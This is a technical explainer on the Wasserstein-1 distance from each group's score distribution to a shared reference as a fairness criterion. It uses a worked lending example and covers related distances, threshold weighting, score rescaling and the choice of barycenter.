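# Wasserstein-1 distance from each group's score distribution to a shared reference as a fairness criterion in machine learning

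## Scores, groups and the fairness criteria in use

Many machine-learning models give each person a score that an institution uses to make a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or offer a job interview. A fairness criterion is a condition on how these scores, or the resulting decisions, compare across groups of people. One such criterion is the weighted distance to the reference. To compute it, an auditor measures the distance from each group's score distribution to a shared reference distribution, multiplies it by the group's share of the population, and adds the results. The distance used is the Wasserstein-1 distance from optimal transport, which is the smallest average amount that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. A total of zero means that every group has the same score distribution.

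A score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that often stands for an estimated probability, such as the probability that an applicant will repay. A threshold turns the score into a decision, which is positive when the score is strictly above the threshold. Groups are based on a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age, and whoever runs the check decides how to divide people by it. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) combined race and sex to get four groups on one dataset, and split loan applicants at age 30 on another. The choice matters because a comparison between groups can miss disparities inside them, as *findr* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) points out for credit scoring.

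### A lender with two groups

Take a lender whose scores estimate the chance of repayment.

| Group | Share of applicants | Scores, each equally common within the group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves half of each group: the people who score 0.7 and 0.9 in A, and those who score 0.6 and 0.7 in B. Members of A who score exactly 0.5 are not approved. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.8, it approves a quarter of A and nobody in B.

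Two functions describe a group's score distribution. The distribution function takes a score and returns the share of the group at or below it:

$$F_a(u) = P(S \le u \mid \text{group } a)$$

Here $S$ is the score of a randomly chosen member. For the lender, $F_A(0.5)$ and $F_B(0.5)$ are both 0.5, while $F_A(0.8)$ is 0.75 and $F_B(0.8)$ is 1. The approval rate at a threshold $t$ is $1 - F_a(t)$.

The quantile function runs the other way. It takes a rank within the group, expressed as a share $v$ between 0 and 1, and returns the score found there. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) gives the usual definition:

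$$Q_a(v) = \inf\{u : F_a(u) \ge v\}$$

The quantile $Q(v)$ is the lowest score at which the distribution function is at least $v$. The definition uses the lowest such score because the distribution function can rise in steps, as it does in the lender's data. No score has exactly 60% of group A at or below it, so $Q_A(0.6)$ is 0.7, the first score at which the share is at least 60%. The median score $Q_A(0.5)$ is 0.5 in group A, while $Q_B(0.5)$ is only 0.4 in group B, even though the two groups have the same approval rate at the threshold of 0.5.

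### Four criteria

**Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity or independence, holds when all groups have equal rates of positive decisions at the threshold in use. Exact equality is rare in real data, so people often check the ratio between groups' rates instead. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) builds on the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a selection process has disparate impact if the minority's success rate is at most 0.8 times the majority's.

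**Strong demographic parity**, a term from Jiang and colleagues, holds when all groups have the same score distribution, so that positive rates are equal at every threshold. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) applies the same condition to models that predict any real number. It requires the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two distribution functions at any point, to be zero for every pair of groups. For the lender, this distance is 0.25.

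**Equalized odds** holds when all groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion and also gave a version for scores, which requires the score to be independent of the group given the true outcome. Every threshold on such a score satisfies equalized odds.

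**Calibration within groups** holds when, among members of a group who receive the score $s$, a share $s$ has the positive outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define it this way in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* and prove that it conflicts with balanced errors outside special cases. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, use a looser definition, which requires only that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) treats the two definitions as the same, but they differ. If applicants with a score of 0.2 repaid 35% of the time in both groups, the scores would meet the looser definition and fail the stricter one.

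An auditor can check either form of demographic parity from scores and group labels alone. Equalized odds and calibration also require the true outcome. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) note that in many problems nobody outside the institution can get it. Like demographic parity, the weighted distance to the reference can be computed without outcomes. It measures how far a model is from satisfying strong demographic parity.

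### Why one threshold is not enough

The lender satisfies demographic parity at 0.5. Here are its approval rates at a few other thresholds.

| Threshold | Approved in A | Approved in B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 75% | 75% | 1 |
| 0.45 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.65 | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0% | 0 |

Parity at 0.5 is close to an accident of where the scores fall. It holds over a range of thresholds that includes 0.5 and ends just below 0.6. It fails on either side of that range, and wherever it fails, the lender also fails the 80% rule. This matters because lending thresholds change. Medina-Olivares and colleagues list loan capacity, risk appetite and regulatory requirements as causes.

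New York City's rule for yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools has the same weakness. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the calculation. The auditor finds the selection rate of each race, ethnicity and sex category and divides it by the rate of the most selected category. The rules also define a "scoring rate", which Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, describe as the rate at which members of a category score above the sample's median. Comparing scoring rates tests demographic parity at a single threshold, the median. Suppose a hiring tool produced the lender's scores for sixteen applicants, twelve from A and four from B. The median would be 0.55, half of each group would score above it, and the ratio would be 1. An employer who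 then interviewed only people scoring above 0.8 would interview nobody from B.

Equalizing groups' positive rates at one threshold can increase disparity at others. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a bank-marketing dataset of 41,188 people in five age groups, where the task is to predict who will take out a term deposit. One of their baselines adds a different constant to each group's scores, chosen to bring about demographic parity at a threshold of 0.5. They measured disparity as the gap between each group's positive rate and the whole population's, summed over the groups. The adjustment cut disparity from 0.135 to 0.018 at the 0.5 threshold, but raised average disparity over a hundred thresholds between 0 and 1 from 0.134 to 0.367. This can happen because adding a constant shifts a group's score distribution without changing its shape.

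Some methods require even less, only that groups have equal mean scores. They use the mean because it changes smoothly, whereas a yes-or-no decision jumps at the threshold and is awkward to optimize. Kleinberg and colleagues call equal averages a version of statistical parity, but it is a weak one. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals the approval rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so two groups have equal means whenever the gaps between their approval rates cancel out across thresholds. Suppose everyone in a third group, C, scores 0.6, which is also A's mean. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves all of C and half of A. At 0.65, it approves none of C and still half of A. The two approval rates differ at every threshold between 0.3 and 0.9.

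Demographic parity at one threshold does not imply equal mean scores, nor do equal means imply demographic parity. Groups A and B have equal approval rates at a threshold of 0.5, but their mean scores are 0.6 and 0.45. Demographic parity does ensure equal approval rates at the threshold an institution uses today, while equal means may not ensure them at any threshold anyone would want to use.

### The criterion

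Write $P_a$ for the score distribution of group $a$, $p_a$ for the group's share of the population, and $R$ for the reference distribution. The weighted distance to the reference is

$$D = \sum_a p_a \, W_1(P_a, R)$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1(P_a, R)$ is the smallest average distance that the group's scores would have to move for their distribution to match the reference. It is in the same units as the score, so a value of 0.1 means that the scores would have to move by 0.1 on average. Because it compares whole distributions, it also depends on differences in spread and in the tails, which a comparison of means does not measure.

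The criterion compares each group's score distribution with a common reference distribution, $R$. $R$ could be the pooled distribution of the whole population or a compromise computed from the groups, and the value of $D$ depends on the choice.

The weights $p_a$ make the sum an average over people, so each applicant counts equally. For the lender, the weights are 0.75 for group A and 0.25 for group B. A distance of 0.1 from the reference therefore adds 0.075 to the total if it is group A's and 0.025 if it is group B's. As a result, the total can be small even when a small group's scores are far from the reference.

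If $D$ is zero, every group's score distribution matches the reference, so the groups match each other and strong demographic parity holds. The converse is true when the reference is the pooled distribution, because if all groups are identical, the pooled distribution is identical to them too. It can fail when the reference comes from outside, such as last year's applicants, because the groups can have identical score distributions that differ from the reference, making $D$ positive.

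### Where it came from

The link between Wasserstein-1 distance and group fairness predates this criterion. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) starts from the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly, and examines when this also produces statistical parity between two groups. The result depends on the earthmover distance between the groups, another name for a Wasserstein-1 distance.

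Feldman and colleagues then used the distance to repair data. They replaced each person's value on a numerical feature, such as a test score, with the median, across groups, of the values at the same within-group rank. In their hypothetical example, a man with 500 on the SAT and a woman with 750 hold the same rank among their own sex, so both are assigned 625. They proved that the resulting distribution minimizes the sum of earthmover distances to the groups' distributions. $D$ is that sum with population weights, applied to a model's scores instead of its inputs.

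Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, also worked on the inputs. They showed that a model predicting re-arrest still gave racially disparate predictions when race was left out as a variable, so they removed all information about race from the criminal-history data before training. Del Barrio and colleagues extended repair to several features at once. They acknowledged that they used Wasserstein distance partly for convenience. In their analysis, the natural distance for fairness was total variation, another measure of the gap between distributions, but it is hard to compute with.

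Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to scores instead of data and gave a better reason for using the distance. They wanted to make all groups' score distributions identical while changing as few decisions as possible, without knowing which threshold anyone would use. So they drew the threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculated how many decisions they would expect to change. This number is the weighted sum of the Wasserstein-1 distances from each group's score distribution to the reference, and they chose the reference that minimizes it.

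They did not use that one formula throughout, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. They used the weights to choose the reference and to bound the error from working with a finite sample, but the penalty they added during training is a plain sum that counts every group equally. To rank methods in their experiments, they preferred pairwise disparity, which adds up the distances between pairs of groups and so doesn't depend on a reference.

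## How the Wasserstein-1 distance compares two groups

Optimal transport is the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. Here the distributions are those of two groups' scores. A transport plan lists what share of the first group moves from each old score to each new one. It must cover the whole first group and produce exactly the second group's distribution. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, is the smallest average distance moved among all such plans.

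Suppose the lender wants to turn group B's scores into group A's. In each group, a quarter of the members have each score. Here are three of the possible plans.

| Old score in B | Plan 1: reverse the order | Plan 2: keep the order | Plan 3: one overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average distance | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

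No plan costs less than plan 2, which matches equal ranks. To see why, look at the first and last rows of plan 1. One applicant goes from 0.1 up to 0.9 while another goes from 0.7 down to 0.3, a total of 1.2. If they swap destinations, the total drops to 0.4. Such a swap never raises the cost. For any two starting scores $x < x'$ and any two destinations $y < y'$,

$$|x - y| + |x' - y'| \le |x - y'| + |x' - y|$$

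We can turn any transport plan into one that preserves the order of people's scores by repeatedly swapping the destinations of two people whose order the plan reverses. The total distance moved under the new plan is no greater than under the original.

The order-preserving plan (plan 2) may not be the only optimal plan for W1. Plan 3 ties with it at 0.15, but lifts the applicant at 0.6 over the one at 0.7, which the second applicant could fairly resent. Squaring the distances breaks the tie, because the last two rows then add up to 0.05 in plan 2 and 0.09 in plan 3. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) uses the order-preserving plan, which is always unique and is optimal for both W1 and W2.

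A plan may also split people who share a score. Everyone in group C scores 0.6, so turning C's distribution into A's means moving a quarter of C to each of A's four scores, an average distance of 0.2. A rule that assigns one new score to each old score cannot do this. Jiang and colleagues recount that Monge's 1781 formulation allowed only such rules and that Kantorovich's 1942 formulation removed the restriction.

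### From ranks to thresholds

Since the cheapest plan matches equal ranks, W1 is the average gap between the two quantile functions:

$$W_1(P_A, P_B) = \int_0^1 |Q_A(v) - Q_B(v)| \, dv$$

For the lender, the gaps at the four ranks are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. When the two samples are the same size, computing the distance only requires sorting both lists and averaging the gaps at each rank.

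Now plot the two distribution functions on one graph, with scores along the bottom and shares up the side. At height $v$, the horizontal gap between the curves is the difference between the groups' scores at that rank. At score $t$, the vertical gap is the difference between the shares scoring at or below $t$. Adding up the horizontal gaps gives the area between the curves, and so does adding up the vertical ones. Therefore

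$$W_1(P_A, P_B) = \int_0^1 |F_A(t) - F_B(t)| \, dt$$

The positive rate at threshold $t$ is $1 - F(t)$, so the vertical gap is also the gap in positive rates. When scores run from 0 to 1, the integral is the average of that gap over a threshold drawn uniformly from the whole range:

$$W_1(P_A, P_B) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U[0,1]} \, |P(S_A > t) - P(S_B > t)|$$

The lender's approval rates differ by 0.25 when the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.3, between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.6 and 0.9, and are equal elsewhere. The three ranges together cover 0.6 of the scale, and 0.6 times 0.25 is again 0.15.

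When scores don't run from 0 to 1, W1 must be divided by the length of the scale to give an average gap in rates. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) does this. For example, credit scores from 300 to 850 span 550 points, so a distance of 55 points between two groups is an average gap of 10 percentage points.

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes the "area between cumulative density function curves" (ABCC), which for two groups equals W1. The paper also proves that the gap between mean scores is never larger than W1. For the lender the two are equal, because B's score is never higher than A's at the same rank. For A and C the mean gap is zero and W1 is 0.2. The paper adds that some threshold always gives a gap in positive rates equal to the gap in means, but this requires smooth distributions.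 The lender's distributions are not smooth, so its mean gap is 0.15 but its approval rates differ by either 0 or 0.25, depending on the threshold.

### Decisions that change

Jiang and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that three quantities are equal: the average distance scores move under the optimal transport plan, the gap between the two groups' positive rates averaged over a uniformly distributed threshold, and the expected share of decisions that change when the optimal plan moves one group's scores onto the other's.

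Moving a score from $x$ to $T(x)$ changes the decision only if the threshold lies between them. If the threshold is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, this happens with probability $|x - T(x)|$. The B applicant who moves from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore has a 20% chance of getting a different decision. The average chance across the group equals the average distance moved, so the lender should expect to change 15% of its decisions about B.

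A plan can change many decisions without changing the approval rate. At a threshold of 0.5, Plan 1 reverses all four decisions about B, but B's approval rate is 50% both before and after. Plan 2 changes none of those decisions. When a plan preserves order, everyone who crosses a given threshold crosses it in the same direction, so no changes cancel out and the share of decisions changed equals the gap in approval rates.

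W1 counts every changed decision equally, whether the lender newly approves someone who would repay or newly refuses them.

### Other distances

Many distances besides W1 are zero exactly when two groups have identical distributions, but they behave very differently when the distributions differ. The table compares the lender's two groups before and after B's top score moves from 0.7 to 0.701.

| Distance | What it measures | A and B | After the small shift |
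|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Average gap between scores at the same rank | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| W2 | Root-mean-square gap between scores at the same rank | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Largest gap in positive rates at any threshold | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total variation | Largest gap in the groups' shares over any set of scores | 0.75 | 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | Average log ratio of the two probabilities | Infinite | Infinite |
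| Maximum mean discrepancy | Largest gap in averages over a family of smooth functions | 0.40 or 0.14 | 0.40 or 0.14 |

Total variation jumps to its maximum because 0.7 was the only score the groups had in common. In real samples of finely graded scores, two groups often have no values in common, and Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for using a Wasserstein distance. Without shared values, total variation between the samples is 1 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, whether the groups have nearly identical scores or are at opposite ends of the scale. The samples can be smoothed into densities first, but then the result depends on the smoothing. Han and colleagues' second metric, the area between density curves, has this problem because it is twice the total variation.

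Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, add that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is very sensitive to small changes in the tails. They also object that maximum mean discrepancy depends on the kernel, the function that sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. The table therefore lists two values for it, 0.40 for a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 and 0.14 for one with a bandwidth of 1, neither of which is in units of score.

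The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is a more serious alternative to W1 than total variation is. In *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) note that it is never larger than total variation and suggest that it avoids total variation's oversensitivity. It does so only partly, because if everyone in one group scores 0.6 and everyone in another scores 0.601, both distances are 1, while W1 is 0.001. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that small W2 distances imply small Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances, but only if scores have a bounded density, which is not the case when everyone in a group has the same score.

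Still, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 1 is reasonable here, because a lender with a threshold of 0.6 would approve everyone in the second group and no one in the first. W1 is tiny because only a narrow range of thresholds falls between the two scores. Kolmogorov-Smirnov is the better choice for someone who needs a guarantee at every threshold. When scores run from 0 to 1, W1 is never larger than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, so a limit on Kolmogorov-Smirnov also limits W1, but not the other way round.

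The choice among Wasserstein distances depends on how much weight large gaps should get. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, compare W1 and W2 with a third version that uses only the largest gap at any rank, which is 0.2 for the lender. W2 gives extra weight to large gaps, and Chzhen and Schreuder prefer it because it connects directly to squared prediction error. Only W1 equals the average gap in positive rates, so it is the natural choice when scores lead to yes-or-no decisions.

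### Thresholds that nobody uses

That average covers every threshold from 0 to 1, and no lender considers them all. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, give the example of a company that offers discounts to the customers most likely to leave. Its budget covers only the highest scores, so differences among low scorers affect nobody's discount. Forcing those scores to match can make predictions worse for no benefit. They propose measuring the area between the distribution functions only from the lowest threshold in use, $\tau$, upwards:

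$$\int_\tau^1 |F_A(t) - F_B(t)| \, dt$$

If the lender never sets its threshold below 0.6, the formula gives 0.075, half of the full W1. This value is lower only because the formula adds up gaps over a narrower range and does not divide by the range's width. The average gap over thresholds from 0.6 to 1 is 0.19, larger than the 0.15 average over the whole scale.

Two other proposals limit where the fairness requirement applies. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires groups to match only in the upper part of the distribution. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires groups to have equal shares of scores below each threshold in a chosen list. If the list includes every possible score, the groups' full distributions must match.

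All of this assumes that someone knows where the threshold will be. Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, point out that one organization often produces a score and another makes the decisions. Some lenders use scores to set a price instead of applying a threshold, in which case the whole scale matters.

When there is partial knowledge, reweighting is better than cutting off part of the scale. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, replace the uniform threshold with any probability distribution $\mu$:

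$$\int |F_A(t) - F_B(t)| \, \mu(dt)$$

A lender could estimate $\mu$ from the thresholds it has used before. The framework also allows other comparisons of the two rates. For instance, squaring their difference gives Cramér's distance, and subtracting their logarithms compares the rates by their ratio, as the 80% rule does.

The weakness of this reply is that the result depends heavily on $\mu$. The measured gap is zero if the lender's threshold is uniform between 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.25 if it is uniform between 0.6 and 0.8. An institution that chooses $\mu$ after seeing its scores can get almost any result it likes, so an auditor should insist on evidence for the choice. A threshold uniform over the whole score range is crude, but the institution cannot adjust it to change the result.

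### Rescaling without reordering

Institutions can still tune the scores. Suppose the lender relabels them as follows, keeping every applicant in the same order.

| Old score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New score | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

At every rank, A and B are now 0.01 apart, so W1 drops from 0.15 to 0.01. Nothing has changed for the applicants, because for every old threshold there is a new one that approves exactly the same people. Becker and colleagues warn of this trick, in which someone shrinks the parts of the scale where groups differ and stretches the parts where they don't. It can also happen unintentionally. For example, a logistic regression produces a probability and the linear term it is computed from, which rank people identically but have different W1 distances.

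Their solution is to draw the threshold from the population's own scores instead of from the scale. Pick an applicant at random, approve everyone who scores higher, and record the gap between the groups:

$$\int |F_A(t) - F_B(t)| \, dP_S(t)$$

Here $P_S$ is the pooled distribution. The lender has sixteen applicants, twelve from A and four from B. Seven of the sixteen have a score at which approval rates differ by 0.25, so the result is $7/16 \times 0.25$, or about 0.11. The relabelling does not change this result.

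Becker and colleagues show that this equals W1 after replacing each score with its rank in the whole population. Franks and Miroshnikov found that the equality can fail when people have tied scores, and they corrected it. In the lender example, W1 between the ranks is 0.20 if a person's rank is the share of the population scoring at or below them. The correction instead uses the share scoring strictly below them, which gives the correct value of 0.11.

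The two versions can rank the same disparities differently. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000. They then measured the average gaps in true and false positive rates between women and men, which are W1 distances between women and men with the same true outcome. With uniform thresholds, the gap was 0.161 for true positive rates and 0.118 for false positive rates. When thresholds were drawn from the population's scores, the gaps were 0.107 and 0.164. Most people have low scores, so the second method puts more weight on low thresholds.

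Miroshnikov and colleagues argue that a fairness metric should change when scores are rescaled. If a model predicts income, doubling every prediction doubles the monetary gap between the groups, but a rank-based measure would not change. The rank-based version is better when an institution has a fixed number of places and takes the top scorers, because only the order matters. When the score sets an interest rate or a price, its size matters, so plain W1 is better, ideally computed on the price itself.

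### Which group is ahead

W1 is never negative and is the same in both directions, so its value alone does not show which group has the higher scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore split it in two. One part adds up the gaps at ranks where A is ahead, and the other does the same for B:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \max(Q_A - Q_B,\, 0) \, dv + \int_0^1 \max(Q_B - Q_A,\, 0) \, dv$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance between the score distributions of groups A and B splits into two parts. If members of each group are ranked by score, the first part is the total score gap over ranks at which A scores higher, and the second is the total over ranks at which B does. Comparing the groups' positive rates at each threshold gives the same split, so the first part is also the total gap over thresholds at which A has the higher positive rate. Subtracting the second part from the first gives A's mean score minus B's.

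The entire distance of 0.15 between A and B favours A. The distance of 0.2 between A and C splits evenly, with C ahead at thresholds below 0.6 and A ahead at thresholds of 0.6 and above. These two halves cancel when the means are compared, so A and C have the same mean score.

Becker and colleagues use their rank-based version to report the same kind of split as percentages. On COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, they compared Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. The average gap in favourable decisions was 0.16, and 100% of it was against Black defendants.

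In a credit model trained on 1,000 German borrowers, the gap between women and men who were good risks was 0.083, with 99% of it against women. Removing sex from the inputs reduced the gap to 0.048, and 93% of what remained favoured women. The example is meant to show why direction matters, but the second gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.32), so the reversal may be chance.

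## The shared reference and the weights given to groups

Whoever applies the criterion has to choose the reference distribution, $R$. For the lender's two groups, one choice gives a result three times as large as another for the same scores.

### Five candidates

The simplest reference is the pooled distribution of the whole population. Its distribution function is the average of the groups' distribution functions, weighted by population share:

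$$F_{\text{pool}}(t) = \sum_a p_a F_a(t)$$

Jiang and colleagues use the pooled distribution in one of their disparity metrics and in a simpler variant of their method for adjusting scores after training. Chzhen and Schreuder also compare each group with the pooled distribution when they define versions of unfairness based on total variation and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

The next two candidates are compromises between the groups. The W1 barycenter minimizes the weighted sum of W1 distances to the groups, and the W2 barycenter minimizes the weighted sum of squared W2 distances. Jiang and colleagues chose the W1 barycenter for classification. Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, kept it for classification but switched to the W2 barycenter for regression, where the score is the prediction. Other work on regression, including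 *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020), also uses the W2 barycenter because it is the best common target under squared error. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) measures disparity with W1 but moves scores to the W2 barycenter.

A fourth option is to take one group's distribution as the reference. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) write in *Matching Code and Law* that *Fairness Through Awareness* does this with the privileged group. When there are more than two groups, Feldman and colleagues compare each of the others with a "default" or majority group. They admit that this ignores zero-sum effects among the groups, but say that it reflects current legal thinking about discrimination.

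The reference can also come from outside the population being scored. Johndrow and Lum leave the choice to the user. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests the distribution of the data on which an existing model was trained, so that the model keeps performing well. Unlike a barycenter, this reference can be used without knowing each group's distribution. *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (2023) starts from the W2 barycenter and picks the closest distribution in a family the user chose in advance. In *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) build small synthetic datasets in which each group's outcomes must stay close to a fixed target distribution.

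### Deriving the two barycenters

Scores lie on a line, so both barycenters have simple formulas. The squared W2 distance between two groups is the average squared gap between their quantile functions. The W2 barycenter therefore has the quantile function $Q$ that minimizes

$$\int_0^1 \sum_a p_a \big(Q_a(v) - Q(v)\big)^2 \, dv$$

Each rank $v$ can be treated separately. The number with the smallest weighted squared distance to several others is their weighted mean, so

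$$Q_{W2}(v) = \sum_a p_a Q_a(v)$$

Every group's quantile function rises with rank, so the average does too and is a valid quantile function. For the lender, the W2 barycenter has the scores 0.25, 0.475, 0.675 and 0.85, all equally common.

The W1 barycenter uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. In terms of distribution functions, it minimizes

$$\int_0^1 \sum_a p_a \, |F_a(t) - F(t)| \, dt$$

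The sum can again be minimized separately at each score $t$. Raising $F(t)$ slightly moves it away from the values of groups at or below it and towards the values of groups above it. This reduces the sum as long as the groups above make up more than half of the population. The best value is therefore a weighted median of the numbers $F_a(t)$, which means that groups with values strictly below it make up at most half of the population, and groups with values at or below it make up at least half.

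Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023) prove in *Wasserstein medians* that every W1 barycenter on the line has this form, and that taking weighted medians of the quantile functions, rank by rank, gives the same set of solutions.

With two groups of unequal size, the larger one has more than half of the weight, so the median at every point is its value. The lender's W1 barycenter is therefore group A's distribution, whatever scores group B has. Carlier and colleagues show that this holds for any number of groups if one of them has more than half of the weight. They value the median for its robustness, since corrupted distributions with less than half of the total weight cannot move it arbitrarily far. In a fairness check, though, the same property means that a majority group's scores alone determine the reference.

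When no group has a majority, the W1 barycenter can combine parts of several distributions. Suppose groups A, B and C have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, and everyone in C scores 0.6. Any two groups together outweigh the third, so the weighted median at each rank is the middle of the three groups' scores.

| Quarter of the group | A | B | C | W1 barycenter | W2 barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
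| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

The W1 barycenter has A's scores in the lower half and B's in the upper half.

### When the W1 barycenter is not unique

The W2 barycenter is always unique on the line, but the W1 barycenter may not be. *Relative Wasserstein Spatial Depth for Cluster Number Selection in Distributional Data* (2026) describes the uniqueness of Wasserstein medians as largely open in general. For W1 on the line, Carlier and colleagues show that the barycenter is unique if no set of groups has a combined share of exactly one half.

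Two groups of equal size violate this condition. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.2 and everyone in the other scores 0.8. Any distribution of scores from 0.2 to 0.8 is a W1 barycenter, including the pooled distribution, which has half of its scores at each end, and the W2 barycenter, which has all of them at 0.5. In Feldman and colleagues' SAT example, two equally weighted groups score 500 and 750. The repaired score of 625 is the midpoint, but every score between 500 and 750 gives the same total distance.

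All the minimizers give the same sum, so the tie doesn't affect the value of the criterion, but it does affect the distance of each group. If the reference is the first group's distribution, that group has a distance of zero and the other has 0.6, while a reference at 0.5 gives each group 0.3. An auditor who reports distances group by group therefore needs a rule for breaking ties. The reference can also change abruptly with the groups' shares. If a group grows from 49% to 51% of the population, the reference switches from the other group's distribution to that group's.

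Zehlike and colleagues prefer the W2 barycenter, partly because it doesn't impose the distribution of a "privileged" or majority group on everyone else. They also argue that a score's usefulness falls ever faster as the score moves away from the truth, which favours squared distances. But the first reason depends on the weights. If A made up 99% of applicants, a W2 barycenter with population weights would differ from A's distribution by only 1% of the gap between the groups, so it would nearly impose the majority's distribution on everyone else.

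### The criterion for two groups

Let the groups have shares $p$ and $1-p$, and write $W$ for $W_1(P_A, P_B)$. With the pooled distribution as the reference, A's gap at each score is

$$F_A - F_{\text{pool}} = F_A - pF_A - (1-p)F_B = (1-p)(F_A - F_B)$$

A's distance to the reference is therefore $(1-p)W$, and by the same argument B's is $pW$. Weighting them by population share gives

$$D_{\text{pool}} = p(1-p)W + (1-p)pW = 2p(1-p)W$$

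The W2 barycenter gives the same value, since the same algebra works with quantile functions in place of distribution functions. With the W1 barycenter, the larger group has a distance of zero and the smaller one has a distance of $W$, so

$$D_{W1} = \min(p, 1-p)\, W$$

The table applies these formulas to the lender, with $p = 0.75$ and $W = 0.15$. The outside reference is last year's applicants, who are assumed to have scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often.

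| Reference | A's distance | B's distance | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled distribution | 0.0375 | 0.1125 | 0.05625 |
| W2 barycenter | 0.0375 | 0.1125 | 0.05625 |
| W1 barycenter (A's distribution) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| B's distribution | 0.15 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| Last year's applicants | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0875 |

No reference can give a total below 0.0375, because the W1 barycenter minimizes the total by definition. Any excess over that minimum depends on where the reference is. If the reference is the score distribution of last year's applicants, the total also includes how far the whole population has drifted since then, and A appears to be the group further from the norm. An outside reference makes sense if the institution has a reason to want that particular distribution, but it is a poor choice for measuring the disparity between groups.

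The pooled distribution and the W2 barycenter give equal totals only because there are two groups. In the example with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the total is 0.1095 for the pooled distribution, 0.0975 for the W2 barycenter and 0.09 for the W1 barycenter.

The references also differ in their means. The lender's average score is 0.5625, and with population weights both the pooled distribution and the W2 barycenter keep that average. The W1 barycenter has A's average of 0.6. Chzhen and Schreuder point out that this can matter when the scores are salaries, because an employer can move everyone onto a reference with the same average without raising the budget. Their example uses equal weights, which preserve the unweighted average of the group means, so the total budget stays the same only if the groups are of equal size.

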